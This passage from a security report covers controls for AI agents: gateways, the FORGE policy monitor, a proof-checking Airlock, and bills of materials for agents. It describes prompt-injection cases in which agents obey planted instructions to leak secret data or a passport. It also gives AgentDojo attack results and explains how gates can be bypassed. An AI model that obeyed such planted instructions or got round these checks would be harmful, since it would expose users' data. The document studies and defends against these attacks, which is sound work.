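A network allow-list limits the addresses that the agent's machine can contact, so it also applies to code that never makes a tool call. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and suggests a sandbox with no network route, except possibly to the company that runs the agent's language model. That connection sends the company whatever the agent reads, even if a gate checks every tool call, and few inventories are likely to list it as a data flow.

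Narrow credentials move the check to the system that holds the data. The finance agent's token for the Wiki might let it write to one folder and do nothing else. The Wiki enforces this limit no matter how the request arrives. An even safer design never gives the agent the token and has the gateway add it to permitted requests.

None of these can express a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Ravindran and Deochake point out that network access is fine for a weather query but may be unsafe after the agent has read sensitive files. Their system therefore vets each tool once, before admitting it, and then checks each call against the current task.

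### Checking every call against a policy

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that makes such decisions with Datalog rules. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result, and links it to everything that may have influenced it. When an agent is about to act, FORGE pauses the action, follows the links backwards and applies the rules. For example, this rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data:

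Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

Other rules can derive Allow(a), but a denial always wins. If the rules derive neither, FORGE applies a default that the company has chosen.

FORGE makes the closed-world assumption, which means it treats any fact it has no record of as false. This is safe only if an action needs the missing fact in order to go ahead. Suppose a rule blocks payments that have no recorded approval. If the record of an approval is missing, FORGE stops a legitimate payment, which is annoying but safe. But if nobody has labelled the Ledger as sensitive, HasSecret is false for an email that quotes it, and the HasSecret rule above doesn't block the email. Denying by default doesn't fully solve this, because a rule that allows email "if not HasSecret" has the same flaw.

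FORGE's guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and the facts it uses are accurate. FORGE intercepts actions by attaching to particular agent frameworks and web libraries, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about such code.

In the simplest test of FORGE, an agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to send top-secret data to an outsider. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the data in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent it under any of three policy settings, and it still completed its ordinary task every time. In a system whose agents look up drug labels, agents without FORGE made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. FORGE let none through, all 15 final answers were still correct, and the average run took 67 seconds instead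 of 59.

Blocking can also help an agent do its job. With FORGE, the average success rate of three models on an airline customer service benchmark rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. Nearly all the gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something, probably because it returns the reason for the block and the agent can try again.

The results are less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o to run 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each set-up. Every set-up in this table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

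| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The simplest form of default denial here is a list of permitted tools, which a language model picks for each request. It stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but reduced the ordinary work completed by about ten percentage points. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Under this policy, the agent could do only half the work it could do under the provenance policy, with almost no extra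 security. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably complete more tasks overall, but it still couldn't complete the tasks that a rule forbids.

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the attacker's actions. Without those, the attack success rates under the two FORGE policies fall to 0.2% and 0.3%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this setup.

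### A policy can hold while the world is unsafe

FORGE guarantees that agents follow the policy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) sets out the conditions under which following the policy keeps a company's data safe.

In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate, and requires a rating of at least 7 for every hotel. Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that the contract will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside services reply. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to do so. The Airlock blocks the call without needing to recognise the email as an attack, because no valid proof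 exists for that call.

What the Airlock enforces is a condition on its own records. The family cares about the money that leaves its account. For the budget, three inequalities connect the two:

actual charges ≤ limits given to the payment provider ≤ amounts reserved in the records ≤ €2,000

The Airlock's proof check ensures that the reserved amounts stay within €2,000. The limits stay within the reserved amounts if the Airlock records each payment before sending it and nobody else can issue payments. The actual charges stay within the limits only if the provider never exceeds them. If the provider adds a fee on top, the records still comply with the contract but the family has overspent.

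In general, let s be the state that the records describe and w the state of the world. Write C(s) for "the records comply" and Safe(w) for "the world is safe". Ciliberto and colleagues prove that Safe(w) holds from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent, under seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | Compliance |
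| Coverage | The description of each tool includes everything that can happen to the recorded state while the tool runs | Compliance |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the Airlock's automatic steps between calls keep it there | Compliance |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Compliance |
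| Fidelity | The records go on describing the world correctly | Safety |
| Adequacy | If the records are correct and comply, the world is safe | Safety |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | Extending the result to every agent |

An unlisted connection breaks the isolation assumption. Suppose the travel agent also has a working login to the payment provider and spends €500 directly. If the records don't change, they no longer match the world, so fidelity fails. Widening the tools' descriptions to include anything the agent could do on the side would not help if those things always include breaking the contract, because no call could then have a valid proof. The system would refuse all work, much as a graph with every possible edge contains a dangerous path for every company.

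A contract can be inadequate without any technical fault. For example, it might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match, so every call would comply and the trip would still be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, but they report no measurements of how often agents can find the proofs they need or how much useful work gets done.

A gate can also miss a reason why a permitted change is wrong. A September 2026 article by He and Yu describes a gate for agents' database changes. Its theorems assume that trusted software has captured every fact a change depends on. If one is missing, they write, the omission "is not guaranteed to fail closed", meaning that the gate may let the change through instead of refusing it.

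The same part of the article also states that uncaptured external dependencies do fail closed. This is compatible with the earlier statement if it covers only dependencies that the gate's rules require. In tests, the prototype rejected a change when it had captured a dependency but had no plan for protecting it. The gate has no basis for rejecting a change over a dependency that nobody captured or wrote a rule about. Default denial therefore blocks unlisted actions, because an action has to pass through the gate to take effect, but it doesn't stop a permitted action that is wrong for a reason nobody listed.

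### The finance and support example with gates

Suppose the company routes both agents' tool calls through a gateway that permits only the six recorded flows. If each of the 14 unrecorded connections could work only through the gateway, none of them can now carry data, and only one of the 16,384 possible worlds remains. The gateway has made the closed-world assumption true for these connections, so the search's "no dangerous path found" holds for them. The margin also rises from one to two, because a leak would need both a forgotten connection and a way around the gateway.

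But some connections don't use the gateway. A search connector may run on its vendor's servers, where it uses its own access token to copy the Wiki into an index, then adds search results to the support agent's input. Marketing's newsletter agent has never used the gateway. The company can block both by also putting a gate on the data, so that the Ledger and the Wiki refuse any unlisted reader. Ciliberto and colleagues call this custody, and use it to protect a resource from other parties as well as from the agent.

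| Unrecorded route for Ledger data | Gateway for the two agents | Gateway, plus Ledger and Wiki refuse unlisted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Search connector that the support agent calls as a tool | blocked | blocked |
| Search connector that the vendor runs with its own token | open | blocked |
| Newsletter agent that reads the Wiki | open | blocked |
| Run log that the hosting platform copies into Tickets | open | open |
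| Daily email in which the Wiki sends changed pages to subscribers | open | open |

The run log stays open because the hosting platform writes it without a tool call from the finance agent. The daily email stays open because the Wiki sends out its pages itself, so there is no read request to refuse.

The three completeness statements about flows out of the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki show what else the company has to block. It would need to turn off the Wiki's daily email and send the finance agent's logs somewhere that passes nothing on. If the gates then cover every way out of the three, no dangerous path exists in any remaining world, whatever other agents the company has forgotten. Default denial doesn't remove the problem of implicit channels, because the team still has to think of logs and daily emails before it can block them. But the team now only has to look for kinds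 of exit from three places, instead of every connector that somebody might switch on.

### Where gates fail

General-purpose tools weaken a gateway most. A gateway that permits a shell, like the one in the session Takashita examined, also permits everything the shell's commands can do. A list of tool names is then nearly worthless, and the company has to rely on network limits and narrow credentials, which still apply to the shell's commands. Alternatively, the company could replace the shell with a few specific tools.

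A permitted destination can pass data on. If the finance agent is allowed to write to the Wiki, it can in effect write to anything the Wiki sends its pages to. The gate can check where a request is going but not what the recipient does later, so each entry on the list depends on a judgement about the destination's owner that can go out of date.

Agents can also run outside the gateway, on a laptop or in a supplier's service, and strict rules may lead people to run them there. If approval for a connector takes three weeks, the support department may well buy a tool without going through the security team. Gates on the data limit the damage, but only for data still inside the gated stores. Once somebody exports the accounts to a spreadsheet, the Ledger's gate no longer protects that copy.

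Finally, the gateway can have errors. If we assume, for illustration, that a gateway has a 1% chance of failing, independent of which connections exist, the 9.6% chance of a path through the five dangerous connections falls to about 0.1%. But a single error can reopen all five, and attackers have reason to look for it. This is why Anderson wanted the monitor to be small. FORGE probably only loosely meets that condition, because its guarantee depends on hooks into several frameworks, a record of events that has to keep up with the agents, and a Datalog engine. The Airlock's proof checker is small, but the isolation around the agent and the descriptions of the tools also have to be right.

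### What the stronger claim costs

A working gate supports a claim about connections that nobody recorded, including ones that people will add later. An empty search can't support that claim because it covers only recorded connections. With a gate, the team has to check whether traffic can get around it, instead of whether the inventory is complete. An inventory can be incomplete in an unlimited number of ways, but a gate is a specific piece of software with specific places where traffic might bypass it. Testers can try unlisted calls and see whether they fail. Those tests can't prove that the gate has no holes, but they are better evidence than another search of the same list.

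Blocking unlisted connections also blocks some useful work, and how much depends heavily on how crude the rule is. The two FORGE policies differed in this way on AgentDojo, and He and Yu found a similar difference in their own benchmark. When inputs changed during a fifth of the transactions, a strict version of their gate rejected all of the affected transactions and committed 80.1% of the total. A version that rechecked each one against the current facts committed 92.8%, and no invalid change got through in those runs. More precise rules allow more useful work, but somebody has to write them, and each extra condition could be wrong or left out.

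A company can also limit the inconvenience by blocking unlisted connections only where its policy requires it. The finance and support policy needs strict gates only around the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki. Default denial should cause the finance agent few problems, because its job is narrow and its connections are predictable. The support agent, whose users keep wanting new connectors, can stay open. The support department could connect it to a product handbook without asking anyone, because the gates would stop Ledger data from reaching the handbook.

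## What can a security report honestly claim?

The finance and support team has to report its result to someone who won't read the analysis, such as a manager or an auditor. The usual wording is "no dangerous path found", whether the team ran one search on an old list or spent a month closing every way out of the Ledger. The wording should depend on which it did.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

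With six recorded flows and an empty search, the team can write this:

> On 4 June, the security team searched the six data flows in its inventory and found no route from the Ledger to Outbound. The team has not checked whether the inventory is missing any connections.

A security report can easily claim that its search found no dangerous path among the agents in the inventory, and this is true whenever the search ran correctly. The report should also say where the inventory came from and what kinds of connection the graph leaves out, such as connections through run logs.

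The team can say more if it works out which omissions would matter:

> This result would be wrong if the inventory is missing any one of these five connections: the support agent reading the Ledger or the Wiki, or the finance agent writing to the Inbox, Tickets or Outbound.

The list is more useful than the number because it shows the reader what to check. If the company raises the margin to two, the team can write that at least two connections would have to be missing from the inventory for a dangerous path to exist. The team should add that it counted only connections among the seven known nodes, which leaves out any forgotten agent.

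A probability needs more assumptions, and the report has to state them:

> The probability that an unrecorded connection completes a route from the Ledger to Outbound is at most 10%. This assumes that the inventory lists every agent and store, and that each of the five connections has at most a 2% chance of existing. The 2% is the team's own estimate.

The team should write 10% instead of 9.6% because the higher figure doesn't require the connections to be independent, and because the 2% is a guess, which is too rough to justify a decimal place. The earlier estimate of 0.1 unlisted agents would raise the limit to 20%, so a report that didn't mention the assumption about unlisted agents would leave out half of the estimated risk. The report should also say that the figure covers ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

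Completeness statements let the team rule a path out instead of calling it unlikely:

> On 4 June, no route led from the Ledger to Outbound, provided the inventory listed every flow out of the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki. The owners of the three systems confirmed that it did, using the Ledger's access list, the agent's code and hosting settings, and the Wiki's list of users, connectors and tokens.

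The report should name the three owners and state whether they considered logs and automatic emails. If the finance agent writes a run log, the report should include a separate statement about everything that reads that log.

Finally, if the company blocks unlisted connections, the claim can cover the future:

Only the finance agent can access the Ledger, and it can send data only to the Wiki. No other software can access the Wiki, and the Wiki sends nothing out. As long as these controls work, no software can carry Ledger data to Outbound, not even an agent or connector missing from the inventory.

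Here the report should describe how and when testers tried to get around the controls. The last two claims also need an exception for the company that runs the finance agent's language model. None of the five claims covers employees, who can read the Wiki and paste what they find into an email.

### How vendors describe an empty result

Disclosure varies between vendors, and between pages from the same vendor. The Microsoft training text that calls an empty list "a positive security signal" explains that the algorithm looks only for attacks that begin outside the organisation and reach critical assets. Unlike the training text, Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths* also warns that "attack paths might not appear" if data is missing or doesn't reflect the customer's environment. Results can also be unrepresentative if licences are missing or nobody has marked the critical assets as critical.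 But Microsoft's *Identify and remediate attack paths* attributes an empty page only to the product's focus on real, external threats. An administrator who reads only that page wouldn't think to check for missing data.

Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* is more careful. Google scores valuable resources by how easily a simulated attacker could reach them from the internet, and it warns that a score of 0 "does not mean that there is no risk". The score doesn't account for insiders, unknown software flaws or other companies' infrastructure. Google also distinguishes a score of 0 from no score, which can mean that the simulation doesn't support that type of resource or that somebody added the resource after the last run. Leaving the score out in these cases is much better than showing 0. However, the simulation skips any security warning that an administrator has muted,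 so muting a warning could remove a path from the results without making anything safer.

Amazon publishes a long list of exclusions for a tool that searches for routes through a customer's network. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), a draft for its European Sovereign Cloud, the tool covers only IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. It doesn't report routes that involve other accounts or regions, and it limits how many resources a route can contain. It doesn't read firewall rules, so it can report a route that a firewall blocks. Readers can check this list against their own network, which they couldn't do with a general warning that results may be incomplete.

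The finance and support company wants to know whether its accounts could end up in a reply to a customer, possibly with no attacker involved. None of these products checks for this. The Microsoft and Google products look for attackers coming in from outside, and Amazon's tool looks for routes that network traffic could take. A "no attack path" result could therefore be true even while the support agent quotes the Ledger by accident.

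Claims about inventories need the same attention to scope. Microsoft calls its agent registry "the single source of truth for agent inventory", but customers have needed a particular licence for these security features since 1 July 2026. On employees' own machines, Microsoft discovers only supported products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Defender, so it would miss a homemade agent or one on a Mac. The number of entries also isn't a count of running agents, because Claude Code in 15 project folders on one user's machine appears as a single entry.

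### Marking the gaps in a list

People who secure ordinary software have a similar problem with lists of components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and the components they use in turn. The Log4Shell flaw made the need for one obvious in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the flaw was in a hidden dependency of more than ten million software projects. A company without a list of components had no quick way to tell whether it was affected.

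The current official guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in 13 other countries. It calls for a closed-world list, meaning that if an SBOM doesn't include a component, the recipient should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in that component doesn't affect them. SBOM authors should therefore list every component at every level.

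Authors should also mark any required information that they don't know or have decided to withhold. The 2021 edition called this element "Known Unknowns" and, according to FOSSA, which sells SBOM tools, applied it where an author hadn't listed all dependencies. The 2026 version applies to every required field. Authors can still mark only the gaps they know about, so this doesn't reveal components they have never heard of. CISA's minimum elements don't include completeness checks, though CISA suggests scanning the finished program for unlisted components.

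The closed-world reading suits a finished program better than a company's agents. A program's components stay the same until somebody builds a new version, and CISA asks for a new SBOM with each version. A support department can switch on a search connector without building anything, so nothing prompts an update to the list. CISA acknowledges a similar difficulty with cloud services, which change often and divide responsibility between the company that makes the software and the company that runs it.

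CycloneDX, one of the two SBOM formats that CISA describes as widely used, lets authors state how complete a list is. CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* gives an example in which an application has three libraries and a marker declares both the inventory and the dependency relationships complete. Authors can also describe the two separately and can, for example, state that a file lists every library but not every link between them. The table applies the main markers to the support agent. The last two definitions come from documentation on MetaCPAN for a software library that handles the format.

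| Marker | What it would mean for the support agent's connections |
|---|---|
| Complete | The inventory lists all of them |
| Incomplete | The team knows that some are missing |
| Unknown | The team looked but can't tell whether any are missing |
| Not specified | Nobody has said |

The difference between "unknown" and "not specified" shows whether anybody looked. Most agent inventories today probably belong in the last row, but readers treat them as if they were in the first.

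These markers are close to the completeness statements database researchers use, but they don't quite fit the example. A dependency entry in CycloneDX lists what a component needs. If the support agent's list is complete and doesn't include the Wiki, the agent doesn't use the Wiki. The same marker on the Wiki would cover what the Wiki needs, not what reads it, so it wouldn't rule out the newsletter agent. CycloneDX can also record data flows and their direction, but its summary of the markers mentions only components, services and dependency relationships. To declare that the inventory lists every flow out of the Wiki, the team would probably have to add its own note.

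### Bills of materials for agents

Several 2026 proposals extend the idea to agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a record of what an agent can access, remember and change. It lists the agent's tools, its credentials, the other agents it communicates with and the actions that need a person's approval. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that it had the fields needed to reveal every type of risk they had defined, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. This result measures whether the record has the right fields, not whether the entries are complete.

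An author can mark a single field in this record as unknown, but can't mark whether the list of tools is complete. If the support agent's record lists two tools, a reader can't tell whether the agent has only those two or the author stopped looking after finding them. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that incomplete records can hide risk.

They also tested whether a program could spot changes between two versions of a record. It identified all 33 changes they made, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. The program would help a team that updates its records whenever an agent changes, but it wouldn't reveal the search connector. Nobody entered the connector, so the two versions would be identical.

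Another approach is to generate the record automatically. Wang and colleagues use AgentFlow to produce bills of materials from source code, which saves people from filling in forms, but the list will omit anything the analyser misses. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, released a format for agent bills of materials with a program that validates it. Validation checks that a file has the right form, so a list that omits a tool can still pass.

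Adding CycloneDX's markers to these formats would be easy, as would recording who vouched for each list and when. Getting someone to vouch that a list is complete would be harder, but the company would learn something about its inventory from that difficulty.

### What the rules require

Most of the official documents on bills of materials for AI are advice. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems in May, for use with the general SBOM elements. TechInformed reports that they add details such as the model's identity, the properties of its training data and the infrastructure it depends on. The elements describe what an AI system consists of, not which agents can read a company's Wiki.

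The G7 guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts it with parallel duties under the European Union's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. CISA's 2026 document also creates no new requirements, but it notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

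That duty falls on companies that make products, so it would apply to a supplier that sells the support agent as a product. The supplier's SBOM would list the agent's software libraries, but not what the support department connected to the agent afterwards. The registry of agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe is closer to what a path search needs, but it is only a recommendation.

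An auditor who wants evidence about connections may therefore have to ask for it. CISA advises organisations that any contract calling for an SBOM should also cover its scope and the marking of unknown information. A company buying an agent could likewise require the supplier to say whether the list of the agent's outgoing connections is complete.

### In defence of the plain result

A security team could reasonably object that all this asks too much of a simple search. Every verification relies on a model. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* explains that the tool builds a model of the network's configuration and sends no traffic, and engineers use such tools without mistaking the model for the network. The searches also find real paths, as AgentFlow's did. A report whose result is always "unknown" doesn't help anybody decide what to fix. CISA has a practical reason for asking for a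 closed-world list, since an SBOM would be of little use if readers could never conclude from it that a flaw doesn't affect them.

Most of this is right, and it is a good reason to keep running the search, but it doesn't justify leaving the model out of the report. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues, addresses the same problem in program analysis. An analysis is sound if it accounts for everything a program could do. The manifesto argues that practically no analysis of large, real programs is sound, because tools skip features that are hard to analyse, such as code that a program generates while it runs. It calls such tools "soundy" and describes the compromise as sensible, but argues that their developers should state which features they leave out and examine how much the omissions matter.

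Wang and colleagues do this fairly well for AgentFlow. They report its coverage and the risks it missed, and they warn that it needs updating as the frameworks change and that it doesn't trace data inside a tool's own code. A user can act on these warnings, for instance by reading the code of any tool that handles confidential data.

Disclosing a specific gap, such as "The team has not checked the Wiki's connectors", tells readers what still needs to be checked, so it is more useful than always answering "unknown". A general warning that "the inventory may be incomplete" is true of every inventory, so readers will learn to skip it. The disclosure should appear next to the result, because a manager who receives one line from a report won't look up the exclusions in the vendor's documentation.

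The manifesto's advice is harder to follow for a deployment than for a program. A programming language has a manual, so a tool's author can go through the language's features and note which ones the tool ignores, but no manual lists every way data can move around a company. The team could have disclosed every omission it knew about and still left out the run log, because nobody had thought of it yet.
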